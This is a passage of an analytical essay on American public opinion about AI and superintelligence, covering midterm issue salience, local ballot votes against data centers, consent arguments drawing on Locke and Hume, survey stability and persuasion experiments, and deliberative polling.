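| Pew Research Center, July | The one issue candidates should discuss, in respondents' own words | Less than 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| Punchbowl News, spring | Congressional staffers' view of voters' top three issues | 6% | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |
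| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important in respondents' vote | 35% | Economy, 85%; Iran war, 64% |
| Gallup, October | Issues "extremely important" to respondents' vote for Congress | Data center construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |

Other surveys just before the election put the economy first. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters on election day called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for everything else.

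A few candidates did campaign on data centers. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. His win is weak evidence that the issue helped him, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, with a net gain of at least 262 state legislative seats.

If AI is the deciding issue for few voters, an election result can't prove that the public has refused superintelligence or that it approves of a re-elected president's AI policy.

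### Which dangers move people

People who say AI is moving too fast may have very different worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which worries might lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025.

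The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Like other forced-choice methods, this greatly limits acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says.

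Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (here, the danger that AI could cause human extinction), and existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates this pattern by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

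The test measures only how messages compare, so a theme could finish last and still persuade many people. It also didn't require anyone to sign or send anything. Three messages are too few to judge a theme well. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without one message that did very badly, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The existential risk messages might also have done better with different wording. The researchers take extinction seriously but favor campaigning on everyday harms, so the result supported the approach they preferred.

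Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the poor showing: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The message test can't distinguish these from a simpler explanation, that many people don't believe the danger is real. In a YouGov poll from late May and early June 2026, 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

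In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. At most 22 points of that 65% can have come from people who agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, so at least 43% of Americans, or about two-thirds of those who said AI was advancing too quickly, did not agree with that claim.

Many people who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be thinking about work. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A worker with that fear might be satisfied if companies automated more slowly or the government paid for retraining, even if research on superintelligence continued. General worry about AI is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks of superintelligence, and polls that ask about it by name are a better source.

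One can also read too much into the 50% who disagreed. The claim was that everyone will certainly die. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten should disagree with that, and may well still think the risk is far too high to take.

Low salience helps explain why governments have done so little about a worry that most people share. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public doesn't rank an issue highly. Their focus groups suggest that even jobs, the strongest theme, may not change this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to workers themselves to retrain.

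### The data center votes of November 2026

On the day of the midterms, some Americans also voted directly on data centers, which AI depends on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them, as they had in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

CNBC is not quite right to describe all 41 measures as restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures that passed and either limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and 13 that failed and would have helped or endorsed them. The remaining measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required a review of certain developments, including data centers, and voters rejected it.

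The results are more convincing because a "yes" would have restricted data centers on some ballots and helped them on others. This variation was accidental, but it resembles the way a pollster checks for acquiescence, by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Voters nearly always approved the restrictions and always rejected the measures that would have helped data centers. A habit of agreeing, or of rejecting anything unfamiliar on a ballot, would have produced a different pattern.

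The measures themselves varied a lot:

- Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. That still allows small ones.
- Boulder City, Nevada, rejected a proposal to add data centers to the approved uses of one area of land.
- Grove City, Ohio, passed Issue 28, which requires voters' approval for any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or consume over half a million gallons of water daily.
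- Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires voters' approval for a proposed data center site if the project costs more than $450 million.

The last two are especially relevant to consent. Developers can now build a large data center in Grove City only if voters approve it. Issue 28 sets out which projects need the public's approval and how the public gives it, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence leaves "strong public buy-in" undefined. Voters can therefore write a requirement for public approval into law, at least for buildings.

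A vote like this is much better evidence of refusal than a poll. Voters know that the result will decide what a developer may do, and every eligible resident can take part, while a poll reaches only a few. Voting no may also mean giving up the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that, as Trapnell notes, data centers can bring.

Nine of the 40 results are weaker evidence because those measures were non-binding, which makes them closer to polls with a very large sample. The 40 results also come from fewer than 40 places. Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for four of them, all on rezoning land, and Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. These towns are not a random sample of the country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is already causing a fight. Counting measures also doesn't distinguish narrow wins from landslides.

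But polls of wider populations found similar opposition. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one. The salience objection therefore looks weak for data centers, because majorities opposed them in polls and some towns made that opposition binding when they had the chance.

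Voters' reasons for rejecting data centers were mostly local, so the votes don't amount to a refusal of superintelligence. Trapnell lists water, electricity, noise and the amount of land the sites take up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years. Voters might also have rejected a factory that made as much noise and used as much power.

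AI itself probably mattered to some voters. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, and answers to AIPI's questions about hypothetical data centers suggest that rules on AI would win over a minority of opponents. The election results can't show how many voters were concerned about AI itself, because ballots don't record whether someone opposed a data center out of fear of extinction or of a higher electricity bill.

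The votes also decided only where companies may build data centers. A company that can't build in Piqua, which banned data centers outright, can train the same model in another county or country. Voters who oppose a local data center may accept one elsewhere, and many of them presumably use services that run in other towns' data centers.

EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Superintelligence may never face that test, because its risks wouldn't be confined to one town and the United States has no national referendum in which everyone exposed to them could vote.

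### Whether using AI means accepting it

Defenders of the industry point instead to everyday use of AI. If that use matters more than what people tell pollsters, the public has already consented.

Use of AI and opposition to it overlap too much for use to count as consent. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 19% thought the pace was about right. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either banned or delayed until it is safe. Of that group, 27% had never used an AI tool, so about 73% had. Roughly 47% of all respondents had therefore used AI and also wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed.

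Some of the keenest AI users are also among the most worried about it. Trippenbach and colleagues grouped survey respondents in five countries by their attitudes. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", used AI avidly and trusted it more than most people do, enough to let it manage their money, but they were also acutely worried about its risks.

A defender of the industry could reply that people's actions can bind them, whatever they say. John Locke made the classic argument of this kind in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Few people ever formally agree to obey their government, but Locke argued that anyone who enjoys the benefits of its territory, by owning land there, lodging for a week or merely traveling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. By the same reasoning, someone who enjoys the benefits of AI has agreed to let the industry develop it.

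But Locke put limits on tacit consent that the industry's version leaves out. In his view, a traveler who uses a country's roads has to obey its laws only while he is there, and he becomes a member of the society only by express promise. By analogy, a chatbot user has agreed to follow the company's terms of service while she uses the product, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to whatever the company builds next.

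David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". He argued that a poor peasant has no real choice about leaving his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. In Hume's view, the man does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying.

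Unlike Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping overboard, a chatbot user can close her account without coming to harm, unless her employer expects her to use AI. The more important difference is that jumping gets the passenger away from the captain, while closing an account doesn't protect the user from superintelligence. If a company builds it and loses control of it, she is in as much danger as people who still subscribe and people who never used a chatbot.

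Hume added that consent can be implied only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice. Hardly any users can believe that about superintelligence. A person who gives up her chatbot loses its help, while AI develops almost as fast as before. She can therefore reasonably keep using it while wanting the law to stop everyone, much as a driver can support a lower speed limit without driving slower than everyone else. Voters in Grove City were in a different position because their decision applied to every developer.

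The industry's argument is strongest for paying customers. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta have said they intend to build superintelligence, and subscriptions help pay for it. A subscriber who knows this perhaps shares some responsibility for the outcome, but she can't consent to the risk on other people's behalf by paying.

Everyday use is better evidence of whether people want to keep the AI they already have. In YouGov's poll, 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, a far more even split than on the pace of development. Campaigners who claim that the public rejects AI altogether have to explain why so many people keep using it. Attitudes to current AI matter for the Sanders–Casar bill because its clause on "precursor characteristics" might cover some current models. People who support a ban on machines that don't yet exist could change their minds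 if it also took away the chatbots they use.

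## Whether the answers last: repeated surveys and persuasion experiments

Someone who would stop supporting a ban if she learned that it covered her chatbot doesn't yet have a settled stance. Pollsters can look for settled stances by repeating a question to see whether the overall percentages hold, or by asking the same people again to see whether each of them gives the same answer. The percentages can hold even if many people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

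Suppose 640 of 1,000 people say in January that AI is developing too fast. By June, 160 of them have dropped that view and 160 of the other 360 have adopted it. Both polls show 64%, so a campaigner could truthfully report a steady majority. But 320 people have changed their answer, and only 480, fewer than half, said both times that AI was developing too fast.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

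Quinnipiac University has twice asked American adults whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 11-point rise in expected harm is well beyond the 4 or 5 points that chance could plausibly produce.

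Much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no view. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who took a side, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller change than in the headline figures. But Quinnipiac University dialed random telephone numbers for each poll and reached different people, so nobody can tell how any individual's answer changed.

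The two polls' results on medicine are also poor evidence that confidence fell, because the question changed. In 2025, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances", and in 2026, 43% said so about "health care", which also includes insurance claims and appointments with doctors. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from the same months as the 2026 poll, found that 57% expected a positive effect on medical research.

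Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly series with Bentley University, covers a longer period. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Comparing only the 2023 and 2026 figures would miss both changes.

Age groups also moved in different directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen by five or six points.

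Gallup found that views of AI improved between 2023 and 2025, but Rethink Priorities found worry increasing. Its Pulse survey, which interviewed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, found more worry about AI than two surveys from 2023 had. Both results can be right, because people may worry more about AI as it becomes more powerful while also seeing more benefits. Worry hardly changed between Pulse's 2024 and 2025 waves, and 56% of adults in 2025 still worried "only a little bit" or "not at all".

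To compare the surveys, Rethink Priorities calculated a 59% probability that a random person in 2025 was more worried than a random person in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The report wrongly describes this as the share of adults expected to report more worry than they would have in 2023. The figure compares different people, so it can't show how many people became more worried.

Very few pollsters have repeated questions about banning AI. In late 2021 the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* found that 58% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences. In 2023 the figure was 70%. Support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids also rose, by 7 or 8 points. The institute advises caution about a trend based on two waves, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

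A 2023 supplement to AIMS also asked about the proposal closest to a ban on superintelligence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives the statement as "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Sixty-three percent agreed, but the average answer was 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far above the midpoint of 4.

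The supplement also reports a check of whether people were consistent within a single questionnaire. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI down, and with another opposing it. A perfectly consistent person's ratings would add up to 8, such as a 6 for one statement and a 2 for the other. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.3. The tendency to agree with any statement therefore seems to have raised each average by only about 0.15 points, although larger inconsistencies in both directions could have canceled out.

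The 63% from 2023 doesn't form a trend with the 64% from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey and the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation in AIPI's June 2026 survey, because the pollsters described different proposals and offered different answers. AIPI's January and June surveys, which found 62% and 63% for the ban, are easier to compare, although the January survey covered only ten House districts.

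### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center provides the best evidence on whether individuals' answers last. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

It reports how closely their answers matched as a correlation, which is 1 if people keep the same order from most to least worried and 0 if the answers are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States over ten years, 0.55 for views on new data centers in the respondent's area, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People were therefore about as consistent in their opinion of AI's impact as in reporting their own behavior, though their behavior may actually have changed between surveys.

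If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of people answer on the same side of the middle both times. That share is about 72% for a correlation of 0.64 and about 69% for 0.55. About 65% of Converse's respondents stayed on the same side over two years, a much longer gap.

These figures may slightly overstate how consistent people are. The correlation for AI's impact uses only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the others were unsure at least once. But a five-point scale is crude, which makes people look a little less consistent than they are.

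Overall opinion can also shift while the correlation stays high. If everyone became one step more hostile to data centers, the correlation would be perfect even though opposition had risen sharply. Something similar seems to have happened on a smaller scale. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Among people interviewed both times, opposition rose 12.5 points, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase.

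### What one conversation can change

Individuals may also give steady answers only because nobody has argued with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how much argument can change people's views. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

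Talking to an AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, raised it by 8.3 points, and random members of the public raised it by 4.7. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a person who changes her mind after such a conversation hasn't necessarily learned anything.

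When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Together, the experiments suggest that opinions drift back over months rather than days.

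In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a more realistic test, run with Velez and Nikolovski on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of covert argument.

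The policy may seldom have come up in everyday use, giving the covert chatbot few chances to argue. Kalla likewise argues that experiments that pay people to have a political argument with a chatbot probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through one in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that nobody has found such effects outside studies, although campaigns everywhere can use the same models.

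These experiments covered British policies and an American economic policy, so applying them to superintelligence takes some guesswork. If every voter talked with an AI that opposed a ban, and the conversation moved opinion as much as the open one did on economic policy, support for a ban over no regulation would fall from 63% to 42%. If a seventh of that change lasted, support would return to 60% within a year.

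Opinion on superintelligence could be easier to change. Most voters have heard little of the case against a ban, and few can rely on their party for an answer. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, Democrats and Republicans disagreed least about AI regulation, though the gap was still 65 points. People might discount an AI that argues against restrictions on AI, but in earlier research, labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

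Persuasion can also work by making people less sure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it when the AI argued for what they already believed. If that holds for AI policy, a campaign against a ban could make the ban's supporters less committed while barely changing the percentage who say they support it.

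### Political messages about AI itself

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments about AI policy on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read no statement, and the others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The statements combined job predictions with policy promises, so the experiment tested political messages more than factual information.

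The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Of those who read no statement, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. A clear majority wanted intervention whichever statement they read. The optimistic statement mainly affected people who had been pessimistic about AI, so it weakened existing views more than it reinforced them.

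About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could produce gaps of nearly 5 points. They would probably have detected the original 9-point gap between readers of the optimistic and pessimistic statements if it had persisted, but could easily have missed a gap a third that size. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had also won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed.

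The participants knew little about the technology. Only 24% of the control group correctly chose prediction from three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, while random guessing would have given about 33%. Their wish for intervention can't have depended much on technical knowledge, which may be why a politician's statement changed it so little. The experiment doesn't show how a detailed explanation of AI would affect opinion, or what would happen if organized discussion followed.

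People were much less willing to act on their opinions than to state them. Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. The survey company made respondents wait until the end of the questionnaire for the link, which probably reduced the number who signed.

### Page and Shapiro's rational public

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated over half a century, and found no significant change in opinion on more than half of them. They argued that when opinion did change, it usually responded sensibly to events and new information.

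Page and Shapiro accepted that individuals often give inconsistent answers. They thought most people still have an underlying leaning, and that passing moods and misunderstandings push some answers one way and some the other. In a large sample these errors roughly cancel, so the public as a whole can hold a coherent opinion that few of its members could express reliably.

Even when random answers cancel out, they can make a minority's firm support look like a majority. Suppose 30% of people firmly support a ban, nobody firmly opposes it, and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. A poll will show 65% in favor and 35% against. It correctly shows which side has more real support, but more than half of the answers in favor are random. Page and Shapiro's argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that more people favor a ban than oppose it than to the claim that a majority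 has decided on one.

Errors also don't cancel when something pushes everybody in the same direction, such as a slanted question or misleading information from politicians, a danger Page and Shapiro discussed at length. Chatbots could become another source of such errors, because a few companies supply them to enormous numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. The one-point effect of covert argument suggests the influence would be small at first, though eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use a chatbot.

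| Survey | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
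| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

The results fit Page and Shapiro's account fairly well. Demand for regulation, the policy view closest to the ones they studied, was high throughout and rose only slightly. Expectations of harm changed more, which makes sense because people revise their forecasts. Over the same year, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the Quinnipiac polls, and the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, so the growing pessimism wasn't simply a reaction from people who had never tried the technology.

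The jump in opposition to data centers also looks like a response to a specific issue, the intensifying debate over local construction. People turned against data centers without becoming more pessimistic about AI's overall impact. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so it wasn't just one party following its leaders.

Gallup's figures are harder to explain. Page and Shapiro would want a reason for both the improvement up to 2025 and the reversal, and it is easy to invent reasons after the fact. Researchers could test their theory more strictly by predicting how opinion would respond to an event such as a serious accident caused by AI. The series are also very short compared with the decades that Page and Shapiro studied, and none of those in the table includes a question about superintelligence.

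### How long a refusal has to last

A refusal made by an act, such as saying no, doesn't need to last long. If a patient says no on Monday, the surgeon may not operate that day, even if the patient would have agreed on Tuesday. Durability matters more when the public hasn't acted and someone claims that its stance amounts to a refusal. That stance should at least outlast a news cycle and survive an ordinary argument. It needn't survive every argument, because people can sincerely hold a view and later change their minds for good reasons.

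Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. If people dropped their opposition to superintelligence after hearing accurate evidence that it was safe, the refusal would have ended legitimately. But a company would have no right to treat the new answers as permission if a barrage of false claims had produced them.

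A reasonable test would be to ask the same people the same question several months apart and count only those who oppose superintelligence both times. For a 64% majority to remain a majority under this test, at least 78% of the people in it must repeat their answer (50 divided by 64). If their answers were as stable as those on AI's impact in the Annenberg survey, the bell-curve assumption implies that about 51% of the public would be opposed both times. If they were only as stable as the answers on data centers, the figure would be about 49%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that when 64% oppose superintelligence in a single poll, steady opponents may make up only about half of the public.

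Consent to superintelligence should face a stricter test, because people may be unable to withdraw it. A legislature can repeal a ban, but it can't undo the creation of a system that nobody controls. Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes, generally requires patients to wait 30 days between consenting to sterilization and having the operation. Similarly, a citizens' initiative to amend Nevada's constitution must win voters' approval at two successive elections.

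Supporters of rapid development could object that delay also does permanent harm, because if superintelligence would cure diseases, some people will die waiting for it. That harm is serious, and it is a reason to ask the public soon and resolve the safety questions quickly. But the public can still choose to go ahead after a delay, and it may not be able to change its mind after going ahead.

Consent does much worse than refusal under the same test. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, only 16% accepted superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, so at most 16% could have held that view steadily. Everyday use of AI doesn't solve this problem for defenders of the industry, because it is not much steadier than opinion. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the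 past month rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain part of that change, and a seasonal drop in use would not show that the public had withdrawn its consent to superintelligence.

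## What people say after hearing the arguments

People can hold an opinion steadily for months without knowing much about its subject. Most of the control group in Battiston and colleagues' experiment couldn't identify how a chatbot works, and superintelligence is harder to understand than a chatbot. A critic of the polls can therefore accept that the majorities are real and even lasting, but still object that they have no authority because most respondents don't know enough.

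If a patient signs a consent form without understanding the operation, the surgeon has to explain it and ask her again. Supporters of deliberation want to treat the public the same way, giving a random sample of people time to study and discuss an issue before recording their opinions. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide only "broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals for regulating AI.

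### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Its purpose, as Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx explain in *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to find out what a representative group would think about an issue if its members had the time and resources to consider it properly. It has four steps:

1. Organizers draw a random sample that resembles the population and ask its members what they think of a set of proposals.
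2. Participants study briefing materials that experts have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the original questions again, and the organizers compare the two sets of answers.

*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a large American example from September 2019, when 523 people traveled to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

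People may also change their minds because of something in the news. Organizers can allow for this by questioning a control group, whose members answer at the same times but don't deliberate. The effect of deliberation is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. If support for a proposal rises from 60% to 70% among participants and from 60% to 64% in the control group, deliberation accounts for six of the ten points.

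Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls. Hewitt and colleagues say that average opinion often shifts substantially and that participants learn a measurable amount. In four American polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Those polls covered topics including emissions targets and alternative energy, so the method can be used on technical subjects.

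*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, alongside control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covered AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI systems. The act would have required companies to tell people before a high-risk AI system made an important decision about them, and to explain the decision afterwards.

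The act regulates programs that make predictions and decisions about people, such as who should get a job or an apartment, and doesn't cover generative AI, let alone superintelligence. A participant could form a well-informed opinion about the right to an explanation without considering whether companies should build a machine that might escape human control.

The groups were also small. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 9 points between the final answers of the lab's two national groups, and 18 points between those of the two Colorado groups. Comparing each participant's answers before and after can detect smaller changes, because answers vary less within one person over a few days than they do between people.

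Industry criticized the act, and the governor called a special legislative session in August 2025 to settle its future, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Colorado later replaced the act.

### Twenty minutes of arguments

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a cheaper method. Respondents read a briefing and a series of arguments online, then give their opinion. They never meet other participants or question an expert. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results from 1,202 adults, whom the program recruited from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefing and arguments beforehand.

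Respondents read five arguments for and five against, in alternating order, on a proposal to make AI pass government tests before anyone uses it for important decisions. Critics argued, for example, that so much caution would hurt innovation and that companies already test their products voluntarily. The table shows the share of respondents who found each side's arguments at least somewhat convincing, and final support in this survey and in a similar one from March 2024. Respondents read no separate arguments about audits.

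| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before use, for AI that makes important decisions | 77–84% | 59–69% | 81% | 79% |
| Audits of such AI once it is in use | None | None | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data if the government asks | 78–80% | 59–66% | 72% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes that people share publicly | 83–84% | 53–57% | 83% | 80% |
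| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 84% | 80% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74–81% | 60–64% | 81% | 74% |

A majority found each argument convincing, even those that contradict each other. Some of this is probably acquiescence, so the gap between the two sides is more informative than either figure. But people can also find an objection convincing and still want the policy. The most successful argument against testing was that it would let federal bureaucrats build their own biases into AI. Since 69% found that convincing and 79% favored testing, at least 48% must have done both.

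Some of the 79% who favored the testing proposal were reluctant supporters. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", only 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9% of the sample favored a proposal they found no better than tolerable.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* offers some evidence against the claim that people want regulation because they don't understand AI. In its survey, 93% of respondents with postgraduate degrees favored testing, compared with 75% of those with no more than a high school education. If ignorance were producing the support, we would expect more of it among the less educated. But education isn't the same as knowledge of AI, and the Future of Life Institute's survey found that wariness rose with one measure of knowledge and fell with another.

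The Program for Public Consultation had people read the arguments before asking whether they favored each proposal. Without an earlier figure to compare with the 79%, we can't tell how the arguments affected support. We also can't assume they had no effect, because in the poll on SB 1047 that Colson and Ball designed together, the supporters' lead shrank as voters read more.

In its briefing, the Program for Public Consultation told respondents that some experts fear highly intelligent and autonomous programs that "could become uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm, and that other experts consider these fears exaggerated. It also said it would return to such long-term concerns. It then asked about deepfakes and autonomous weapons, but not about any measure that would stop or slow the development of more capable AI.

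In March 2024 the Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters whether the United States should work to establish an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects, and they favored it. This seems to be the closest that any survey presenting arguments first has come to asking about superintelligence. But supporters may want the agency to make large projects safe, not to stop them.

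The weapons treaty is also a useful comparison because it is an international ban on a kind of AI. After respondents read that a United Nations agency would inspect countries' weapons, and that countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage, 74% were in favor and 26% against. Shared safety standards got less support in AIPI's question, which raised a similar objection about China, but its respondents could say they were unsure. Among those who took a side, 68% were in favor. So the threat of rivals who ignore the rules doesn't seem to destroy support for international limits, at least for weapons. But a country would give up much more under a ban on superintelligence, including possible cures for disease.

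### The Swiss citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly gives its members more time than a deliberative poll usually does, and lets them write their own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one that met for four days in November 2025. EPFL is a federal technology university in Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland.

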